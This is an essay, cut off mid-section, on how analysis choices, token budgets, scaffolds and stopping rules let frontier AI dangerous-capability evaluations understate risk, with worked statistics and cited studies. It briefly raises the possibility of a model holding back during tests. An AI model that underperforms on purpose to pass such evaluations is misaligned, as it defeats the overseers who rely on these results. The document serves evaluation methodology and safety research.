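# Researcher degrees of freedom in interpreting frontier model evaluation results

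## What frontier model evaluations are and how results become safety claims

Frontier model evaluations are tests of what the most capable AI models can do. An evaluation includes the tasks given to a model, the test conditions, the scoring, and the analysis that turns scores into a result. Some evaluations measure coding or mathematics and help customers compare products. Others test for dangerous capabilities. These usually cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

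Evaluation results can affect when developers release a model and what safeguards they add. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or take other action. In August and September 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened protections against misuse for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. If a developer underestimates a model's capabilities, it can give attackers a tool. If it overestimates them, its safeguards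 can block legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer systems.

### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the evaluation themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. The Forum reports that most frontier developers keep the team that tests a model separate from the team that builds it, and some may also keep the testers separate from the people who decide on release.

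Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular also evaluate models before or around their release. OpenAI describes three kinds of outside help: independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which subject experts probe a model directly.

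*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that outside testing depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models, though by December AISI had published results on two of OpenAI's. Outside evaluators also have little time. Until recently, they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Leading companies have since promised them access like an employee's. Apollo Research welcomed this in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that it may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

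### One evaluation from start to finish

Testing a model for cyberattack ability generally begins with a threat scenario, an account of how someone might use the model to do severe harm. OpenAI's testing of Astra began this way, with scenarios the company had already written into its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as "Critical" if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal.

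Evaluators cannot test a model on a real power grid, so they write or borrow tasks that stand in for the scenario. One of OpenAI's sources was ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. A perfect score can mean great skill, or it can mean that the answers were in the training data, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

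Building the second set was sensible, but people at the company decided to do it after seeing a result, and nobody outside the company can know whether they would have done the same if Astra had scored 60%. Methodologists call a choice like this, with more than one defensible option, a researcher degree of freedom.

Evaluators also choose which version of a model to test and how to set it up. A developer has many versions, saved at different points in training, some with safety training and some without. OpenAI reported Astra's scores for the configuration it offers to approved security specialists, not for the one that ordinary users get. The model runs in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. OpenAI calls this the harness and, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), notes that a scaffold which tracks progress and retries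 failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes with a simpler scaffold. Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write. When a model fails, they can accept the result, or they can look at what happened, decide that the scaffold or the budget caused the failure, and try again.

Each attempt by the model at one task is a run. Models' behavior can vary between runs, so careful evaluators repeat them and must then say which ones count. AISI later tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into the network in every completed run, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but an infrastructure fault stopped the earlier model's twelfth run after 11 successes,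 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier model's result is 11 of 11 if that run is excluded, or 11 of 12 if it counts as a failure. The choice doesn't change the conclusion here, but it might in a closer case.

A grader then scores the runs. Grading is easy when a program can check whether an attack worked. It is harder when the output is a plan for a biology experiment, which experts or another language model must mark against a rubric (a list of criteria). After the results come in, evaluators read through the runs to look for cheating, refusals that hide what the model can do, and impossible tasks, and they decide whether to change the scores.

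Someone must then summarize the scores as a number. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an easier network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one would think either that the model usually fails or that it typically completes about two thirds of the attack.

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, the performance evaluators compare it with. For GPT-6 Astra, the baseline was mainly GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyberattack ability, made the same comparison in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Success on its "Hard" challenges rose from 17% with Sol to 39% with Astra, and neither model solved any of its "Elite" challenges. This comparison does not show how Astra performs relative to human specialists.

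The developer then judges the results against its threshold. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, after further tests in which experts watched Astra take over a host computer through a hardened browser, it concluded that the model had reached that level. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number, so people had to judge whether the evidence was enough. Anthropic faces the same difficulty in biology. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed that Anthropic's next model had not crossed the company's higher threshold, but asked what kind of higher number would have crossed it.

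The developer publishes its results and conclusions in a system card and decides whether and how to release the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections and at first restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic also restricts access, by releasing one model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is for everyone, while Mythos has fewer and is for organisations that apply for access.

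### How far chance can move a score

Suppose evaluators give a model 100 tasks, one run each, and it solves 55. With another 100 tasks of the same kind, it might have solved 51 or 60. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate near 50% on 100 tasks, that is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. If the tasks are similar enough that a model that solves one tends to solve others, the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

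A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, in this case from 45% to 65%. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true pass rate. The Forum's account of industry practice says that assessment results "may include" such intervals.

Suppose an earlier model is known to solve 50% of such tasks. To judge whether the new model is better, researchers can calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a result of 55 or higher if the new model's true rate were also 50%. Here it is about 0.18. Researchers commonly call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which in this example would take at least 59 solved tasks. But a p-value of 0.18 does not show that the two models are equally able. The interval still extends to 65%,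 and a model that solves 65% of the tasks may be much more dangerous than one that solves half.

Chance affects results more when there are few runs. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 21 points. The newer version may well be better, but these runs alone are not enough to establish that.

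Evaluators produce a false positive when they flag a safe model as dangerous, and a false negative when they pass a dangerous one. Suppose that real danger begins at a true pass rate of 60%, and that evaluators flag any model that solves at least 60 of 100 tasks. They will wrongly flag a model with a true rate of 50% about 3 times in 100, and miss a model with a true rate of exactly 60% about 46 times in 100. If they lower the threshold to 50 tasks, false negatives fall to about 2 in 100, but false positives rise to about 54 in 100. Scientific convention mostly guards against false positives. In this field false negatives can do more harm, and the Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further testing for that reason.

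All of these figures describe only chance variation. The 5-point standard error applies to one scaffold, one token budget and one scoring method, so it does not indicate what the model would have scored under other reasonable choices.

### From a measurement to a safety claim

"The model solved 55 of 100 tasks under these conditions" is a measurement, and adding more tasks will not turn it into a safety claim such as "the model cannot meaningfully help an attacker." In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a biochemist who writes on AI and biology, proposes that readers of evaluations ask two questions common in laboratory journal clubs: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support? Spotting errors planted in published laboratory protocols, for example, does not show that a model can help someone rescue a failed experiment. The two skills may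 overlap, but inferring one from the other requires separate evidence.

*Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, names three main assumptions needed to turn evaluation results into a safety claim about an existing model. First, the evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. 100 tasks on writing exploits provide little evidence about a model's usefulness for deceiving a company's staff. Second, the tasks must be good proxies, meaning that a model that fails them must be unable to do the dangerous thing. This assumption fails if an attacker can reach the same end by another route. Third, the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A score of 55 understates the model's ability if a better scaffold would have raised it to 80.

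According to the Forum, some developers use expert performance as the threshold and are reassured when a novice with a model still falls well short of it. This further assumes that the risk stays acceptable until people come close to expert level. The Forum also suggests that results may need an expiry date, since users keep finding better prompts and tools after a model's release.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder than showing that it has one. A model that does something dangerous in a test can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that the model failed under those test conditions. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can set a lower bound on ability but not an upper bound. OpenAI could support its verdict on Astra with a handful of successful attacks. Anthropic's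 verdict on Mythos 5.1 was a rule-out, a claim that the evidence shows a model to be below a threshold, and it depended on all the assumptions above. The company said that it held the judgement "with some uncertainty".

Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators halt development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. The Forum is more hopeful, and holds that tests can show that the risk is low enough if the model still lacks a skill that an attacker needs. The two positions are closer than they look on misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out this risk if they can get more out of a model than any attacker could, for instance by taking a version without safety training and training it further on the dangerous task. They doubt that evaluators manage this at present. They see no way to justify ruling out the risk from a model that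 might act on its own, because evaluators would have to find the limit of what the model can do, and it might be holding back. In both cases, a model's failure on a test is still some evidence that it lacks the capability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the evaluators tried to draw the capability out.

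## Researcher degrees of freedom and the pull towards reassuring readings

How hard to try is only one of the choices evaluators make in getting from a model's runs to a conclusion about the model. In the early 2010s, psychologists began to work out how this freedom affects results. Their analysis also applies to AI evaluation, with the important difference that the pull there is in another direction, towards reassuring readings.

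### Where the idea comes from

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. For example, in roughly 30 articles from a single journal, some researchers discarded reaction times below 100 milliseconds as too fast to be real, while others used cut-offs of 150, 200 or 300. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them, including the one that gives the hoped-for result.

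"False-Positive Psychology" reports an experiment that shows how far researcher degrees of freedom can go. Twenty undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After an adjustment for father's age, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. A song cannot change anyone's age, but the data were real and the statistical methods were legitimate.

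They then simulated 15,000 experiments in which no effect existed and counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave a p-value below 0.05. With a single fixed analysis, this should happen 5% of the time.

| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Add 10 people per group if the first test finds nothing | 7.7% |
| Choose between two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
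| Control for gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three experimental conditions, or not | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each freedom looks minor on its own. Together they make a false discovery more likely than not.

### Why one honest analysis is still exposed

The simulated researcher runs several tests and reports whichever one worked. Many real researchers can truthfully say that they ran only one test, but Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* why that defence fails.

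Let *y* be the data, φ the set of analysis choices, and *T* the result. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance computes *T*(*y*; φ). One who "fishes" computes a result for every φ available and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers instead compute *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). Such a researcher performs one analysis, but the choice of analysis depends on the data, and different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable choice. A p-value is calculated over all the datasets that chance might have produced, so it depends on how the researcher would have analyzed those other datasets.

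Gelman and Loken discuss a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women near peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy combined the two colours and compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. Durante and colleagues, in the same journal and year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and excluded the rest. Gelman and Loken accept that Beall and Tracy did not try many comparisons and pick the best. But if only pink had shown the effect, Beall and Tracy could have reported pink alone, under the same theory, without feeling that they had made a choice.

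The same thing can happen in an AI evaluation. Suppose a model solves 52 of 100 tasks, and a score of 50% or more would raise concern. While reading through the runs, an evaluator discovers that solutions to six of the solved tasks were already online, and drops those tasks. The score becomes 46 out of 94, or 49%. This correction is sensible, but if the model had solved 47 tasks, the evaluator might have had no reason to look for leaked solutions, or for broken tasks that the model should have solved, and would have reported 47%. The evaluator does only one analysis in either case. Still, if only scores above the threshold are checked for errors, corrections can move a score below the threshold but never above it.

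Several better-known problems resemble this one. Fraud means inventing or falsifying data, which nobody in these examples did. P-hacking, as Simonsohn defines it, means exploiting degrees of freedom, "perhaps unconsciously", until the p-value falls below 0.05. That is one use of researcher degrees of freedom, and forking paths can mislead even when nobody p-hacks. Publication bias affects finished results, when authors submit and journals publish the ones they prefer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, raises a similar concern that developers might test or disclose selectively. Adding tasks reduces random noise, but an exclusion rule that lowers scores can keep lowering them however many tasks there are.

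### Which error is convenient

Psychologists usually hope to find an effect, so flexibility tends to produce false positives. In safety evaluations, it tends to produce false negatives, because it is often more convenient for the developer to find that the model lacks a dangerous capability and can be released without added safeguards.

Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies should "invert the usual priorities of behavioral science" and guard first against false negatives. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety. They also reject "no significant difference" as evidence of safety and criticise existing uplift studies for inadequate samples.

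Small samples are a bigger problem when the convenient result is a null one. A psychologist who wants a significant result from random data has to get lucky or try several analyses, but an evaluator who wants a non-significant result only has to run a small study. For example, ten attempts by each of the two versions of Mythos Preview were too few to distinguish them.

There is some evidence that scientists favour null results when these suit them. *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred* (Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues, 2019) examined 250 articles on animal behaviour in which researchers had randomly assigned subjects to groups and then checked that the groups did not differ in a way that could distort the experiment, such as in body size. A significant difference is unwelcome because it casts doubt on the experiment. By chance, about 5% of the articles (12 or 13) should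 have reported one, but only four did.

Chuard and colleagues call one possible cause "reverse P-hacking", in which researchers adjust the data or analysis until a difference stops being significant. They expected this to leave a cluster of p-values just above 0.05, but found none. They think it more likely that researchers left out unwelcome tests. The study is therefore better evidence that researchers prefer null results than that they manufacture them through analysis choices.

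### The argument and its premises

The case that flexibility makes safety evaluations too reassuring has four premises:

1. More than one analysis of the results is defensible.
2. Some of these analyses put the model above the danger threshold and others put it below.
3. The analyst chooses among them after seeing results.
4. Something makes the analyst more likely to choose a reading below the threshold.

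If all four premises hold, published evaluations will clear dangerous models more often than the stated error rates suggest, though any of the premises can fail in a particular case.

The same data can support more than one defensible analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents analyse public datasets on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave different agents opposing beliefs, and the agents tended to reach opposing conclusions. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports. A majority of human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training passed 31 in a sample of 40. But the human reviewers agreed with one another only modestly, so deciding which analyses are defensible is itself partly a matter of judgement.

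*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines studies in which researchers use a language model to label text. The researchers choose the model, the prompt wording, the settings that control randomness, and the rule for turning the model's output into labels. These studies were not safety evaluations, but safety evaluations offer at least as many choices, including all of these when a language model is the grader.

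Some scoring choices have very large effects. Stein-Perlman (2025) reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Google DeepMind first gave a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. With any threshold between those figures, the two methods would have led to opposite verdicts on the same model.

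Often there is no such figure, and the threshold itself is open to interpretation. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. According to Stein-Perlman, the company did not say what score would indicate danger. Test results also did not settle whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that models had become too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, and that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

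Many psychologists have admitted to making choices about their data after seeing the results. Nuzzo (2015), in *Fooling Ourselves*, cites a survey of more than 2,000 US psychologists in which 58% said they had looked at their results before deciding whether to collect more data, and 43% said they had decided to discard data only after checking how this affected the p-value.

AI evaluators have to make some choices after seeing results, because they can only spot cheating or a broken task by reading the runs. Other late changes are harder to judge. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that it no longer considered its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, a valid basis for a rule-out. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models did not repeat this and said only that the models scored below the threshold. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but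 an outsider cannot tell what it was, or whether anyone had seen the new scores when the company changed its approach.

Developers have an obvious financial motive to favour reassuring readings, since safeguards take time and drive away customers. The experiment by Miao and colleagues suggests that a belief is also enough to bias an analysis. Each agent read a short paragraph stating a view, along with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, but none was told to reach a particular result. The agents then tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds before picking one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as each side decided what to try next, and widened again when they picked a final model.

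Two of the agents found almost the same small negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration views took the link as evidence. The one with pro-immigration views attributed it to differences between countries and added statistical controls. Even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real link, the two sides still reported different effects. These were AI agents in assigned roles, but 42 teams of human researchers had earlier shown a somewhat larger gap on the same question.

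*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that most evaluations err towards underestimating the worst case, because tests set only a lower bound. This bias does not depend on the analyst's beliefs, so a preference for low readings adds to it.

### How often the lowest reading clears a dangerous model

Suppose a model's true pass rate is 55%, the danger threshold is 50%, and each reading of the results has a standard error of 5 points. Any reading below 50% is then a false negative. If the analyst fixes one method in advance, the probability of a false negative is about 16%, because the reading has to fall more than one standard error below the true rate.

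Suppose instead that the analyst has four independent readings and reports the lowest. The chance that all four stay above 50% is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.50. The analyst therefore clears the model about 50% of the time, roughly three times as often as with the fixed reading. The rate is the same if the analyst computes the readings one at a time and stops at the first one below 50%.

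Real readings are not independent. If four analysts score the same runs in different ways, a lucky set of runs raises all four scores. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of readings, the lowest of the four falls below the threshold about 37% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, the figure is about 28%, and with perfect correlation it is 16%, the same as for a single reading.

The calculation may also understate the problem, because it assumes that every method averages 55%. Methods can differ by much more than chance would explain, as the DeepMind example shows. If one of the four gives scores 10 points lower than the others on average, that method alone would clear the model about 84% of the time.

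The analyst's preference alone determines whether selective reporting pushes a result up or down. An analyst who always reports the highest of four independent readings will flag a model with a true rate of 45% about half the time, even though that rate is below the threshold.

### Selective scrutiny

An analyst can produce this pattern just by checking some results harder than others, without comparing two readings. Barlow, in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, describes how physicists do this. They compare a new measurement with accepted theory or other experiments. If it disagrees, they look for a bug in the analysis and usually find one. They keep fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable, and then they stop. In Barlow's view, they should stop only when they honestly believe they have dealt with every substantial error.

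Even when every correction is right, the remaining errors bias the result, because nobody looks for errors that push it towards the expected value. As a sign of this, Barlow mentions a group of precise measurements from two particle colliders that agreed with one another and with theory "far too well", given their stated uncertainties. The physicists were biased against claiming anything new, which makes particle physics a closer parallel to safety testing than psychology is.

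Other fields show the same habit. Nuzzo describes a 2004 study that followed three molecular biology laboratories through 165 experiments. In 88% of the cases where results did not match expectations, the scientists blamed the way they had run the experiment. They gave expected results little or no scrutiny. In 2013 an undergraduate found that Gelman had got the sign of a variable wrong in a published paper. Gelman said he had missed the error because the results "seemed perfectly reasonable".

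The errors evaluators find depend on which scores they check. Evaluators surprised by a high score look for leaked answers, cheating and tasks that are too easy, and correcting any of these lowers the score. When a score is surprisingly low, they look for missing tools, refusals and a token budget that ran out, and corrections raise it. A team that investigates only unexpectedly high scores will therefore end up with scores that are too low, even if every investigation is sound.

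### Objections

Developers also profit from looking capable, and many exaggerate their results on ordinary benchmarks. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) lists more than 40 practices that fall short of fraud but can undermine reported results, and links them to the strong incentive to report a record score. But a developer can want a high score in coding and a low one in help with biological weapons, and can report both in one system card. The incentives for cyberattack ability are mixed, since security specialists will pay for it but a high score can delay a release.

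Developers sometimes announce unwelcome results. Stein-Perlman's follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. OpenAI later placed Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks. These cases are evidence that developers don't always choose the reassuring reading, but they are weaker evidence about how developers read borderline results, because a company with safeguards already in place loses less by admitting that a model needs them. Its case for safety then depends on how well the safeguards work, which is also open to interpretation.

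A second objection, which the arithmetic supports, is that flexibility hardly matters when the result is clear. If the model's true pass rate were 65% instead of 55%, the lowest of four independent readings would fall below 50% only about once in 200 times. Gelman and Loken likewise say that having many possible analyses would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and precise measurements. But a clearly low score can result from a weak scaffold rather than a lack of ability. Astra's score on Irregular's "Elite" challenges is zero under any method of averaging, but a better scaffold might produce a pass.

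The most practical objection is that evaluators need this freedom. Plans cannot anticipate every broken task or crashed run, and an evaluator who is not allowed to correct them will publish results they know are wrong. DeepMind's recalculated score was probably more informative, since people can make several attempts in real use. Simmons and colleagues agree that a correct interpretation may require leaving some data out, and ask only that researchers also report the result with those data included. The evaluator who dropped six leaked tasks would then publish both 49% and 52%, and readers could see that the verdict depended on the exclusion.

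## Elicitation: how hard the evaluators try, and when they stop

A low score may reflect a model's lack of ability or the evaluators' lack of effort. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with Irregular, gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens per attempt but might solve 30% with 50 million. If the danger threshold is 20%, whether the model crosses it depends on the token budget.

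Evaluators cannot entirely decide in advance how much effort to spend, because they learn how good their setup is by running it. When they decide whether to improve it and test again, they already know whether the score is above or below the threshold.

### How the decision to stop biases a score

Suppose the threshold is a pass rate of 50%. A model solves 42% of the tasks with a simple scaffold, 48% after the evaluators spend a week on prompts and tools, and 56% after a month. A team that stops as soon as the score looks safe reports 42%, while a team that planned a month's work from the start reports 56%.

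Work on elicitation mostly raises scores, so a team whose first score of 60% is already over the threshold has little reason to continue. If the first score is below the threshold, more elicitation could still push the model over it, but a developer that hopes to release the model may be glad to accept the low score.

Evaluators who continue until the model succeeds avoid this bias, but they test a different claim, that the model can do the task occasionally. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Occasional success may be enough for an attacker who needs a single working exploit and can see whether it works. It is much less useful to someone who has 100 recipes for a toxin and no way to tell which is right. More attempts also make a grading error more likely. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts,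 a model that never succeeds has the same 63% chance of at least one apparent success in 100 attempts.

Trying several scaffolds and keeping the best score also raises the result. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 45% with each of five scaffolds, and each scaffold is tested on 100 tasks. If the chance errors in the five scores are independent, the best score will average about 51%. Evaluators can remove this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the model on another.

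### What a larger token budget adds

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores depend on the computing a model uses while it works on a task. The AISI team tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line work), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench (medical advice) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects). They added existing AISI results for ten models on 71 short hacking challenges and five models on the 32-step network attack, bringing the study to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

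Each run on the five main benchmarks had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. The budget was 50 million for the hacking challenges and 100 million for the network attack. When a run exceeded the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. On the main benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers, although a second model ended the run if the first kept submitting the same answer. In half of these runs, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only acknowledged the submission. Each model made five runs per task under each condition, and a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

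The table compares the budgets that published evaluations typically allow with expanded budgets. The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget to show how fast the score was rising.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
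| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means about one and a half more problems solved. TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because its typical budget is already close to the expanded one.

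That typical budget is itself a choice. Published TerminalBench evaluations allow from about 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens, and SWE-Bench Pro evaluations from 473,000 to 16 million. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from raising the budget above the top of each range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an account of the same research for a wider audience, starts lower and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Readers of the two accounts could reach opposite conclusions about how much the budget matters for software engineering.

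Letting the model submit again raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The average gain from the first answer to the best one ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points when the model knew whether its answer was right and 9.3 when it didn't. Feedback helped slightly on SWE-Bench Pro and had no statistically significant effect on the other three. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 14.4 points, but nearly doubling the token budget added only 0.3, so an evaluator who tried only the larger budget would have concluded that extra effort did little.

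Token budgets strongly affect the results of cyberattack evaluations. In AISI's work with Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that the leading models can complete with 80% success. The estimate is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

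According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI kept the 2.5-million-token cap to compare results across models, and because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a time horizon. A fixed cap is reasonable for tracking a trend, although its size affects the result. AISI's estimate of progress over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. But the cap is a poor basis for ruling out a capability, because an attacker can use more tokens.

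### Continuing until the curve flattens

One possible stopping rule is to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the largest budget they tested, which they call the cap:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score at a given budget, and g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, a score that rises from 52% to 55% over the last doubling has a g of about 10. The study describes the remaining growth as weak if g is below 1, so the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

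By this measure, all six models on TerminalBench were still improving at the cap, as were all ten on the short hacking challenges and three of the five on the 32-step attack. The other two models on the attack had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it could get no further and Mythos Preview probably because it was already completing most of the steps. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones, so a budget that was large enough for one generation may be too small for the next.

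The rule is useful for safety testing because it depends on the shape of the curve rather than the score, so a team cannot stop merely because it likes the result. AISI is working on something similar, which it calls "minimum informative budgets".

Chance makes the rule hard to apply. With 100 tasks and five runs per task, one run that succeeds in the second half of the budget adds 0.2 points, for a slope of 0.7, and two such runs give a slope of 1.3. One run in 500 can therefore determine whether the curve counts as flat. FrontierMath had only 60 runs per curve, so a single late success gives a slope of 5.5. Even with no late successes, the true slope could be as high as 16, treating the runs as independent. The SWE-Bench Pro results look like this kind of noise, since Opus 4.5 was still improving at the cap only without feedback, and Opus 4.6 only with it.

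The curve may also never flatten. AISI and Irregular found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points on cyberattack tasks, and *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models on two simulated networks, found no plateau either. Each further gain then costs twice as much as the last, and evaluators eventually stop because of the expense. AISI describes Irregular's proposal to stop instead at the budget where the cost per success is lowest. That is a good way to estimate what an attack would cost, but it doesn't establish the limit of a model's ability, because the model may solve harder tasks at larger budgets.

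Even a truly flat curve shows only that performance has levelled off under the setup tested. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested two open-weight models on ExploitBench, the set of exploit-writing tasks that OpenAI used for Astra. They allowed 2,000 turns per run, but with the ordinary scaffold the models stopped on their own in more than 90% of runs, often after writing that further progress was impossible. The researchers then had the scaffold prompt the model to continue whenever it stopped, which helped for a while. Between turns 101 and 200, one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained an average of 1.57 of the 16 capabilities tested in each task, but between turns 501 and 600 it gained only 0.04.

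An evaluator could reasonably have stopped there, but Kang and colleagues noticed that the summaries carried over from earlier in a run often listed a capability as impossible when the model had only failed to achieve it. They told the model to record such judgements as unproven, and restarted it from a fresh summary when it kept stopping. On 21 tasks that Mythos Preview had fully solved, the second model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, achieved 32.4% of the capabilities with the ordinary scaffold, 53.3% when simply told to continue, and 67.0% with the new method. The limit was 2,000 turns in all three cases.

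### The choice of scaffold

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress. In the third, the model writes a full plan before it starts. Each of five models attempted every question three times with each scaffold.

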